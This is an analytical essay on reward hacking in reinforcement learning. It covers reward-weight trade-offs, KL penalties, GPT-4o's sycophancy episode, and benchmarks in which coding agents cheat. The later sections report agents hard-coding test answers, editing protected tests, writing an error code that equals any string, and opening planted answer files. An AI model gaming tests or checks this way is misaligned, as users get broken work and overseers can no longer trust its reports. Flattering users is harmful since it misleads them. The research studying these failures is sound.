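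Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. They call it reward hacking when optimising one objective lowers performance on the others. Two of their models trained with GRPO made similar trade-offs between the rewards, but GPT-4o-mini, used as a separate judge, gave them opposite verdicts.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Readability before → after | Judge preferred the trained model |
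|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Sarashina | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.86 | 66.0% |

If sacrificing one wanted reward term for another always counts as hacking, then Sarashina and Llama both hacked. But the judge rated Sarashina's translations as improved. Llama may have fared differently because it sometimes stopped writing Japanese altogether. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability, so the readability measure was at fault there as well as the weights.

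Another reason is that some rewards are much easier to earn than others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They call it reward hacking when a model favours the easier reward over the one the user wants to prioritise, even though the user wants both.

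Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward separately before adding them. They also tried giving the length reward only for correct answers, a safeguard similar to Hu and colleagues' for diversity bonuses. Their AIME results show both the uses and the limits of the Pareto test.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
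| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the two GDPO models are undominated. Choosing between them means deciding whether 4.6 points of accuracy are worth a rate of over-long answers 12.1 points higher. The plain GRPO model is worse than the plain GDPO model on both measures, but it would be odd to call this reward hacking, because it trained on the same two rewards and earned less of each. Dominance suggests hacking only when the dominated policy also scores better on the training reward.

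Li and colleagues show how the verdict on a single policy depends on the true weights. In their simplest setup, a short guess always earns the brevity reward and never the correctness reward, while a careful answer never earns the brevity reward but earns the correctness reward with probability ρ. If training gives the two rewards equal weight, guessing scores 1 and careful work scores ρ on average, so guessing scores higher whenever ρ is below 1. They prove that an idealised form of GRPO then converges to guessing, however the model initially behaves.

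If the true reward is w_P × correctness + w_A × brevity, guessing is reward hacking exactly when

ρ · w_P > w_A.

With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, guessing is a hack if careful work succeeds more than one time in nine. On harder problems, where careful work succeeds less often than that, guessing has the higher expected true reward. Both policies are on the frontier in either case (unless ρ is zero), so the Pareto test can't distinguish the two cases.

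In their experiments, a small Qwen model trained on the sum of both rewards gave a wrong eight-token answer to a remainder problem. Lowering the brevity weight delayed this kind of collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. Their remedy is again to give the secondary reward only when the model earns the main one. For a larger Qwen model, this raised the share of problems solved within four attempts from 0.220 to 0.581.

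Li and colleagues choose the main reward by training briefly on each and picking the one that changes the model least. This method selected correctness in every setting they tested. But the size of the change is not evidence of what anyone wants, and a company that cared most about speed would have reason to reject the choice.

A weight can also have a stated purpose. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on an answer score between 0 and 1 plus 0.25 times a measure of retrieval progress, also between 0 and 1. The researchers chose 0.25 partly so that a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. A worse answer can still outrank a better one when their scores are closer. For example, an answer scoring 0.3 with perfect retrieval beats one scoring 0.5 with none. But a reader can check whether the weight serves its stated purpose. This is harder with a method like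 *SAW* (2026), which changes the weights during training because some rewards level off before others, so there is no single set of weights to judge the model by.

### One number or several

Some researchers think the mistake is to combine the objectives into one number. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in 2021 that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that agents should receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective.

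They argue in part that no weights can select certain trade-offs. Suppose the delivery robot can also leave the parcel in a locker after six moves, and the company counts this as 0.4 of a delivery. With an energy penalty of c per move, the locker scores 4 − 6c, full delivery scores 10 − 10c and standing still scores 0. The locker beats standing still only if c is below 0.67, and beats full delivery only if c is above 1.5. No value of c makes the locker the best choice, even though it achieves more delivery than standing still and uses less energy than full delivery.

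The robot could do better on average than it does with the locker by delivering fully on 60% of days and standing still on the others. It would average the same six moves a day but complete 0.6 of a delivery. A company might prefer the locker anyway, because every customer gets something.

This is a problem for fixed weights on those two terms, but not for scalar reward in general, because the company could add a reward term for using the locker. Bowling and colleagues set out five axioms for when a single reward is enough, and discuss a taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They accept that vector rewards can express more goals, but argue that the extra goals violate at least one of the axioms.

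Vamplew and colleagues use the example of a strict priority. A company that would accept no extra risk of injury, however many more parcels it could deliver, has no exchange rate between injuries and parcels, which violates the axiom of continuity. Defenders of scalar reward can call this preference irrational, since almost every delivery carries some risk. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead treats the violation as a limitation of scalar reward, which can't encode goals that have no common measure. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof by Miura that vector rewards can't express every task either.

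Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments bear more directly on hacking. An agent that learns policies for many possible weights can switch when priorities change, and its operators can see which trade-off it made. If the delivery company had seen the robot's best policies for several weights on energy use, it would have noticed that one of them never delivers. But as Knox and colleagues point out, someone often still has to choose how to combine the objectives before the agent can act. Researchers can also log each reward term separately while training on a sum, so they don't need vector rewards to run the Pareto test.

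### Setting a limit instead of a price

The company could instead ask for as many deliveries as possible with an average of at most 12 moves per trip. Policy A satisfies this, and nobody has to decide what a move is worth. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) recommend such constraints for non-negotiable requirements in *Position*. They argue that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own, whereas anyone can check whether a system meets a stated level. Relaxing that level is also a visible decision, harder to mistake for routine tuning than lowering a weight.

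Constraints can reach outcomes that penalties miss. If the robot were limited to an average of eight moves a day, it would deliver on four days out of five. With a penalty per move, it delivers every day if the penalty is below 1 and never if it is above 1. Ramirez and colleagues give a similar example, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε, but if a penalty c · sin x replaces the limit, the minimum is at one end of the interval for every value of c.

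Finding a suitable penalty can also take many attempts. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tried seven weights for each penalty in a navigation task. Every weight worked when the only rule was about looking at a marker, but with a second rule about staying out of lava, most combinations produced agents that broke the rules or navigated badly. Ramirez and colleagues tested 20 penalty weights on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None hit the target, although they concede that a finer search might have found one that did. A constrained method reached it with 15 of 20 settings.

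But a constraint needs a threshold. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes constrained training of language models as requiring the designer to specify a minimum for each constrained objective. A wrong threshold can bring back the original problem. If the company limits every trip to eight moves, instead of limiting the average, the robot can never reach the customer, but it can satisfy the rule by standing still.

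Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit preferences with no natural cut-off. Answer length is an example, since an answer of 4,001 tokens is hardly worse than one of 4,000. A limit also gives the agent no reason to use less than it allows. Under the 12-move limit, a robot that wanders but still delivers in 12 moves does as well as A, even though A dominates it.

A threshold is easier to understand than a weight, so people can more easily say whether it is the one they want. But someone has to ask them. If engineers settle on 12 moves because training went well with that number, the limit is weak evidence of what the company wants, just like a crash penalty tuned the same way.

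## When does maximising a term the designer intended count as failure?

Suppose the delivery company confirms that it wants its robot to visit the checkpoint, and that a bonus of 2 per visit is about right. The robot learns policy D, which enters the checkpoint six times in 11 moves and then delivers the parcel. Nobody can object that the bonus was only a means to delivery, or that its weight was a mistake. The company may still feel that something has gone wrong, and it could check in at least four ways:

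- The task test: did the task reward fall below what training without the term gives?
- The purpose test: did the behaviour serve the purpose of the term?
- The hindsight test: would the designers keep the term after seeing the behaviour?
- The advance test: did the designers accept the cost beforehand?

If the task is just delivery, D passes the task test, because a robot trained without the bonus would deliver no more parcels. It may fail the purpose test, because if the company wanted the robot to visit the checkpoint from time to time, six visits in quick succession are hardly better than one. Whether D passes the other two tests depends on what the company thinks and when.

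Language-model developers often add terms like this, and some publish an ablation, a comparison with training that leaves the term out.

### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek used only reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero to reason. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.

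*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an ablation of the language consistency reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer output that is easier to read.

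By the task test this is a small failure, but it would be strange to call it reward hacking, since DeepSeek wanted readable reasoning and got it. The share of target-language words is only a proxy for readability (a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still impossible to follow), but language mixing was the problem DeepSeek set out to fix, so the term passes the purpose test and the hindsight test. The advance test is harder to apply. DeepSeek seems to have made the 7-billion-parameter model from R1's training data, so it probably measured the drop in task performance only after it had used the reward.

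DeepSeek judged another term, the score from a reward model it trained for helpfulness, very differently. It found that this score could keep rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest, fell. The company calls this reward hacking, and it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. Both terms reduced coding ability somewhat, so the task test can't explain why DeepSeek tolerated only one of them, except perhaps by the size of the loss. DeepSeek's explanation concerns the term's purpose, since a model can exploit biases in the helpfulness scores to earn high marks for answers that people don't prefer.

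Developers still use language terms in their rewards. *Jais 3* (2026), on an Arabic-centred model, describes a penalty that grows with the share of letters in the wrong script. The penalty doesn't apply to code or structured output, where an Arabic speaker may need Latin letters. This exception makes the term's purpose much clearer than a penalty based only on the share of letters would.

### User ratings and sycophancy

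In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

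The update would pass the task test if the task is what OpenAI measured before launch. OpenAI's evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gives no results for the same update without the ratings, so the contribution of that term remains uncertain.

Whether the term served its purpose depends on how we describe that purpose. If OpenAI wanted answers that users like, it seems to have succeeded, because the small group who tried the model before launch appeared to like it. But the company values the ratings because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a model that earns a thumbs-up by agreeing with someone's bad idea makes the ratings less reliable as a sign of problems. Detecting problems is the more plausible purpose, since companies collect feedback to get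 accurate information.

The hindsight test would have given opposite results within a week. OpenAI launched the update knowing that users seemed to like the model and that some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. After seeing how the model behaved in wider use for a few days, it withdrew the whole update, not just the user-ratings term, and it now calls the launch the wrong decision. It still describes user ratings as often useful and might well keep them at a lower weight, so rejecting the behaviour didn't commit it to rejecting the term.

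The advance test is more decisive here than the others. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company had therefore ruled out this behaviour before it trained the model, although it had no adequate way to check for it.

### Length, format and tools

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests several length penalties, meant to save computing time, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives averages over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. The rewards in the last three rows differ only in the penalty.

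| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| No length penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| Fixed penalty per step | 42.7% | 2,930 |
| Adaptive penalty | 46.5% | 4,367 |

Compared with training without a penalty, the fixed penalty more than halves the length of answers but lowers accuracy by 3 points. Comparing the model only with its original version would hide this loss, because accuracy still rose by 0.4 points from that version. The task test therefore has to compare with training without the term, not with the original model.

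The adaptive penalty, which is the paper's own method, passes both the task test and the purpose test and is the more attractive choice for most uses. But a developer who pays for every token could reasonably keep the fixed penalty and accept the lost accuracy.

Format rewards are easier to satisfy without serving their purpose. He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *FrameThinker*, trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting the frames it wanted to see. They first tried rewarding correct formatting, and the model quickly made fewer requests. They explain that answering at once, even with a guess, safely earned the format reward, whereas requesting frames risked a formatting error and a reward of zero.

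For example, suppose that a correct answer and correct formatting each add 1 to the reward, and that a guess is always formatted correctly and is right a quarter of the time. Guessing then gets an average reward of 1.25. Suppose that when the model requests frames, it formats everything correctly half the time and is then right 60% of the time, and that it gets no reward otherwise. Its average reward is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. Without the format reward, guessing averages 0.25 and requesting frames averages 0.3, so requesting frames becomes the better choice.

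The format existed so that software could carry out the model's requests. The model formatted its answers properly but made fewer requests, so its behaviour fails the purpose test. He and colleagues dropped the term. They hardly needed it, because a malformed request already ended the attempt and forfeited the reward for a correct answer. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) similarly describes a model that soon learned its format with no format reward, because the program that checked for correctness looked for answers only between the right tags. Strict penalties can do harm even when the format is simple. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a penalty of −1 for bad formatting punished many correct attempts and hurt training.

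Bonuses for using tools have a similar weakness. In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images and let it write code to crop or measure them. Adding a tool bonus from an earlier system, DeepEyes, lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 66.8% to 65.6%. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 83.1% on one counting benchmark but rose from 84.8% to 86.4% on one visual-search benchmark. A company that wanted a model for visual search might therefore decide that the bonus had passed the task test.

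Such bonuses probably do not teach a model to use tools well. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), the DeepEyes bonus raised the share of attempts with a tool call from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy rose only modestly, to 59.9%. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tests a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool. With the bonus, tool use corrected more answers that the model would otherwise have got wrong, but it also caused more errors on questions that the model would otherwise have got right.

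When He and colleagues gave their model a bonus for every action, whatever the outcome, it sometimes repeated the same simple action in a loop. Giving the bonus only when the answer was correct stopped this, but the model could still ask for the frame number at one moment in the video and then look at a different stretch. It answered correctly and received the bonus for an action that contributed nothing. The task test can't detect this, because accuracy need not fall.

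Some developers do the opposite and penalise tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that deducting 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers cut the average number of calls from 6.83 to 2.77 without lowering accuracy. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) reports that removing a penalty for excess calls lowered benchmark performance by about 9 points. Another term in that reward rewarded the model for covering the steps of a reference solution, which encouraged extra calls that might match more of those steps. An auxiliary term can therefore be worth keeping partly because it corrects for another one.

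### A bonus for finishing quickly

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, compared rewards for a small language model that works on a security task in rounds. A program checks whether it has succeeded. The basic reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. One variant adds

1 − (rounds used) / 20

after a success, and another adds a much smaller bonus for using less time. The researchers trained the model for 1,000 steps with each reward. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 100 runs in scenarios that it had not trained on, and they later selected the best version from each series.

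| Reward | Selected version: success within 5 rounds | Selected version: success within 20 rounds | Final version: success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| Success and round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Success and time bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| All three | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The round bonus lowered final success from 83% to 75%. Normann and colleagues think it encouraged the model to try familiar solutions before it had seen evidence for them. Both models trained with the bonus often did this in their first round. It works only when a new case resembles the training cases. With 100 runs per version, a gap of 8 points has a standard error of nearly 6, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence. But adding the round bonus to the time bonus also lowered success by 8 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

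The task test gives different results for different versions of the same model. The model trained with the round bonus fails the test at step 1,000, but its version from step 400 did slightly better than the best version trained without the bonus. The result also depends on the scenarios used, because the loss in success appeared only in new ones. On the training scenarios, success stayed high under every reward, so the final model wasn't obviously giving up success for speed there.

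The round bonus served its narrow purpose, since the selected version succeeded within five rounds far more often. Normann and colleagues still chose the time bonus. The two had tied at 90%, and they broke the tie by comparing success within 60 rounds (92% against 90%) and the final versions. A user who cared most about speed might have chosen the round bonus.

They had not agreed in advance to give up reliability. They designed the bonuses so that every success would score higher than every failure, and they warned that the number of rounds was only a proxy for cost. But as with Hu and colleagues' diversity bonus, a less reliable model can still earn a higher average total. A model that succeeds 75% of the time, always in round three, averages 0.75 × 1.85 − 0.25 = 1.14, while one that succeeds 83% of the time, always in round ten, averages 0.83 × 1.5 − 0.17 = 1.08.

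### Staying close to the original model

The purpose of the KL penalty, which discourages a language model from drifting away from its original word probabilities, is itself in dispute. Training with the penalty maximises

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a text written by the trained model π, r(x) is its reward and π₀ is the original model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the texts that π writes. It is zero if the model hasn't changed, and β sets how much reward a given change has to earn.

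On one reading, the penalty guards against errors in the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a model towards texts unlike those used to train the reward model, where the reward model's scores are less reliable. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour reduces this risk, much as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty does. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits this reading because it could not use a standard KL penalty and added a reward for general quality to do the same job. On this view, a perfect reward would make the penalty unnecessary.

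Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that we would want the penalty even then. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward. A model asked for a poem would write the same poem every time, and we wouldn't want that even if it were the best one. With the penalty, the best policy is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

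where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from π\*. So on this second reading, the original model is part of the target, and its fluency and variety are things that developers want to preserve.

Suppose a model gives a plain answer 90% of the time, with reward 0, and a better one 10% of the time, with reward 1. The target gives the better answer 0.1e / (0.9 + 0.1e) = 23% of the time if β = 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if β = 0.1.

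The two readings have different implications for a model that barely changes, such as one that goes from 10% to 23%. If the penalty is a guard, the small change is a precaution, but an excessive one if the reward is reliable. When r records whether a mathematical answer is correct, there is little reason to stop at 23%, and the task test rightly counts the penalty as a failure. If the penalty is part of the target and β = 1 is right, the model has done what it should, and a model that always gave the better answer would have moved too far. But developers often tune β to make training work, so their value may be wrong in the same way as any other weight. On either reading, the model earns more reward than it did before training, so "undertrained" is a better criticism than "reward hacking".

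Some developers clearly don't treat the original model as part of the target. During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek replaced π₀ with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. If each phase of such training reached its optimum, k phases would give

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(k · r(x)/β),

which is the same as dividing β by k. In the example with β = 1, the share of better answers would rise from 23% after one phase to 45% after two and 69% after three. The penalty then limits how fast the model changes, and no longer how far.

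In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also replaced the reference every 400 steps during the first stage of training a trillion-parameter reasoning model. When they trained a smaller model without the penalty, the reward eventually crashed as small numerical differences between the software that writes answers and the software that updates the model grew out of control. So the penalty can also guard against unstable training, even when the reward is sound. They removed the penalty in the second stage because they thought it would restrict exploration.

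Korbak and colleagues' argument is most convincing for open-ended writing, where people want variety. They acknowledge that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in translation or summarisation, but they think a range of outputs is still useful there, for example to measure the model's uncertainty.

### Which tests survive

The table leaves out the KL penalty, whose results depend on which purpose we assign to it.

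| Term | Task result worse than without it? | Purpose served? | Kept? | Cost accepted beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's language reward | Slightly, in coding | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| GPT-4o's user ratings | Unknown | Doubtful | Update withdrawn | No |
| Fixed length penalty | Yes, by 3 points | Yes | No | Unclear |
| FrameThinker's format reward | Unclear | No | No | Unclear |
| Tool bonus in CodeDance | Yes, by 1.2 points | Doubtful | No | Unclear |
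| Round bonus | At the end, but not at its best | Yes | No | No |

The hindsight test is the weakest. OpenAI's judgment changed within days, and Normann and colleagues rejected the round bonus partly on a tie-breaker. Developers can also drop a working term because they have found a better one. Their later decisions are useful evidence of what they want, but a test based on those decisions would let them excuse any result by deciding they like it.

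The task test still applies to terms that are only means to the task. A tool bonus meant to improve accuracy has failed if it lowers accuracy, provided that the comparison with a model trained without the bonus uses new cases and equally well-chosen versions of both models. When designers want a term for its own sake, a lower task score is a trade-off, and R1 shows that it can be worthwhile.

The purpose test applies to both kinds of term, and it catches idle tool calls and well-formatted guesses that the task test can miss. But we have to state the purpose separately from the term and measure it independently, or every model that collects the bonus will pass. This also applies to penalties, because penalising what a monitor flags can teach a model to avoid being flagged without changing its conduct.

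If designers ruled out a cost beforehand, as OpenAI did with sycophancy, the advance test counts incurring it as a failure even if users like the result. The test can't settle cases where designers never considered the cost, because they can't foresee everything and some surprises are acceptable. For the delivery robot, the company could write down before training that checkpoint visits should be at least five moves apart and that a delivery may take up to 14 moves. Policy D would then fail both requirements, because it makes six visits in 11 moves and takes 20 moves to deliver.

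## Whose intention counts when a language model is given a task in words?

The delivery company knows its robot's training reward because the company wrote it. Someone who asks a language model to repair a program usually knows nothing about how the developer trained the model, and the model receives no reward for the job. But it can still satisfy the wording of the request without doing what the person wanted, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* treats the request as the everyday counterpart of a misspecified reward.

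Suppose a user asks for a function that adds 20% tax to a price and tells the model not to change the tests, but one test mistakenly requires 115 for a price of 100. At least five things could serve as the reference objective: the words of the request, the tests, what the user wants from the function, the developer's rules for the model (such as OpenAI's Model Spec), and the reward the developer trained the model on. The table judges three possible responses against each of the first three objectives.

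| Response | Words of the request | Tests | User's probable wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20% throughout and reports the faulty test | Followed | One fails | Met |
| Adds 20%, but returns 115 for a price of 100 | Broken | All pass | Not met |
| Adds 20% and corrects the test | Broken | All pass | Perhaps met |

The developer's rules would presumably favour the first response, because it hides nothing. They can also override the user's wish, since a model that refuses to help with a crime disappoints the user without reward hacking. The training reward is the hardest of the five to apply. The user can't see it, and if the developer scored similar tasks by their tests, the reward would favour either of the other two responses.

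### Exploiting a reward and cheating on a task

People use "reward hacking" for two different things. One is misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces behaviour that scores highly under the training reward but that developers did not want rewarded. To establish that this has happened, we need to know the training reward and what the developer intended. The other is task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task that someone gives it in words, whatever reward its developer used. To establish this, we need only the request, the model's conduct and some idea of what the user meant.

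Misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming often occur together. If a developer scores programs by tests, the model may learn to write special cases for those tests and later do the same for a customer. But either can occur alone. GPT-4o's sycophancy is plausibly an example of the first without the second. Users' ratings seem to have rewarded flattery, but a model that praises a bad idea has not cheated on any test. A more trivial example would be a reward model that scores the word "genuinely" higher than its developers intended.

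The clearest evidence for task gaming alone comes from training without any reward. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models to imitate worked solutions to programming problems, including solutions that cheated on the tests. The models then cheated on tests themselves. A faultless reward might also lead to task gaming if it taught a model to persist and the model kept persisting on tasks it couldn't solve honestly, but this is speculation.

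METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, calls any cheating on its tasks reward hacking, although it points out that a model receives no reward for its score on them. It treats the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where doing so earned more reward. That is plausible, but the model could also be imitating examples of cheating or persisting when it should stop. The cause matters for fixing the problem, because better tests in training won't help much if the model learned to cheat by imitation.

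One objection is that the distinction nearly disappears in a model that seeks reward. Such a model would infer how its developer scores it and treat getting a high score as its task, so flattery would be one way of cheating at that task. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 at the end of this section bear on whether such models exist.

### Tests that contradict the request

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of tasks whose tests a model can pass only by departing from the description. They adapted 103 hard programming problems and 349 software repairs from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, respectively. For each task they made one version in which a single test requires a wrong answer, and another in which two tests require different answers to the same input. No program that follows the description can pass, so they treat the pass rate as the cheating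 rate.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer, 54% of those with contradictory tests, and only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems whose tests contained one wrong answer. Some of its methods were elaborate. When tests required one error code to equal two different strings, it wrote an error code that counts as equal to any string.

Zhong and colleagues obtained these results with prompts they had refined to discourage cheating. They also compared four prompt wordings on the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. All four include instructions to implement the function according to the specification and not to modify the tests.

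| Wording | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A | Pass all the tests |
| B | Nothing |
| C | Point out flawed tests; a correct program matters more than passing them |
| D | Stop and explain any flawed test; don't tailor the program to pass |

GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under wordings A and B. Under D, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The wording made no statistically significant difference to how well the models did on the original, solvable problems.

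Passing the tests is a fair reading of at least half of wording A, in which the user asks for two incompatible things without saying which matters more. A careful programmer would mention the conflict, but it seems harsh to call a model a cheat for choosing the half that the user could check. Wording B is less favourable to the model because the user doesn't ask for the tests to pass. Even so, many programmers would treat the supplied tests as part of the specification, since tests often record requirements that a description leaves out.

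Nobody could read D that way. GPT-5's fall to 1% suggests it was mostly willing to follow the user's priority once the user stated it. For o3, the 33% rate under D is much better evidence of cheating than the higher rates under A and B.

Clear wording reduced cheating less on SWE-bench. GPT-5's 54% rate came from a strict prompt modelled on D, and a looser prompt raised it only to 66%. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 50% and 55%. The procedure may partly explain this, because agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received feedback on each failed submission. A model that stopped and explained the flaw presumably got another failure message. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Some of the cheating therefore seems to have happened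 because the models had no accepted way to give up.

A model can also pass by repairing the test. In one task, a faulty test required a copied setting to differ from the original, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed the test to require that the two match. The model had been explicitly told not to modify the tests, so Zhong and colleagues count this as cheating. But the changed test was correct, and Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) write in *EvilGenie* that correcting a wrong test is arguably what we should want. A user who protected the tests on purpose could reply that a model willing to correct faulty tests will also change correct ones when it is mistaken. The user's instruction conflicts here with the user's interest in working code, and the model could have respected both by reporting the faulty test.

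### Tests that accept only one of several right answers

Gabor and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench, but they left most of the problems solvable. Each agent works in a folder that holds the problem, a solution template, most of the test cases and the script that runs them, and it can edit any of these files. The researchers held back up to ten test cases per problem. They count it as reward hacking when an agent writes the required answers into its program or reads them from the test file instead of solving the problem.

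On the nine of 154 problems labeled ambiguous, the tests reject some valid answers or contain a mistake. Sometimes the accepted answer follows an unstated rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. In other cases it is completely arbitrary, and an agent has almost no chance of passing unless it copies the answers or changes the tests. The table shows how often three commercial coding agents copied the answers.

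| Agent | 145 other problems | Nine ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% |

The last column covers only four, three and two problems, too few to determine which agent is worst. But the difference between the columns is large for all three agents.

Whether copying the answers that the tests accept is a fair reading of the request depends on what else the program does. If an agent writes a general solution and then adjusts its output on a few inputs to match the tests, every answer is still valid and the user loses little. Gabor and colleagues accept one such program, which GPT-5, acting as a judge, had called reward hacking. The program calculated the right answers and then matched the number of decimal places that the tests required for particular values. If an agent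 copies answers because it has no general solution, the program will fail on other inputs, and faulty tests don't excuse the copying.

They are similarly relaxed about edits to the test file. If an agent changed an ambiguous problem's tests to accept every correct answer, they say, one could reasonably call the edit benign or even desirable. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, they had not told their agents to leave the tests alone, so such an edit would not break an explicit instruction.

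Partial solutions raise the same difficulty on ordinary problems. On 20.7% of the unambiguous problems, Claude Code submitted a program that took a shortcut, such as solving small inputs properly and returning a fixed number for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify this as misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, because it could be the model's best effort. A user might well want a best effort if the model said it was one.

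Zhong and colleagues had found cheating rates of roughly 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on LiveCodeBench problems with deliberately wrong tests, using similar tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that their own rates on ambiguous problems were higher because models are more willing to copy a valid answer than a wrong one. If so, the models were responding to more than whether the tests pass. But Zhong and colleagues also told their models to stop when a test looked flawed, which could explain part of the difference.

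### Requests that leave permissions open

In *ImpossibleBench*, the prompt usually forbids the exploit. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, deliberately left permissions unstated, because real requests rarely list everything an agent may and may not do. They had language models play text games with access to simulated files. Among the files they planted the answer to the game, source code with a bug, or, in two-player games, the opponent's instructions. Software records a hack whenever a model uses one of these. They told the models to follow the rules of the game but didn't mention the files. In Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden word, nothing forbids opening them.

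Twelve models hacked in an average of 17.2% of three-game runs across the four types of exploit. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models exploited planted bugs in 34.8% of runs and opened hidden answers in 12.7%.

Silence in the instructions excuses some of these hacks more than others. One planted bug lets a player of Tower of Hanoi put a larger disc on a smaller one. The puzzle's rules forbid this, so a model that does it deliberately is breaking its instructions. Reading a file is harder to judge because, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may open files out of curiosity. The software records a hack as soon as the model opens the hidden answer.

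The user's purpose matters too. Someone who asks for a game of Wordle wants to see the model guess. Someone who only wants today's word might be happy for the model to read the file. A company checking whether its answers are secure would be glad the model found the weakness. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that, in general, the same exploit can be a fault or an achievement, depending on the task the designer intended.

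Roth and colleagues also varied the prompt in three games with five models. Hack rates fell when the prompt told the model to follow the rules, and fell further, but not to zero, when it explicitly forbade hacking. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini hacked less when told this. The models responded more consistently to stated limits than to extra pressure to win, which suggests that open permissions caused some of the original hacking.

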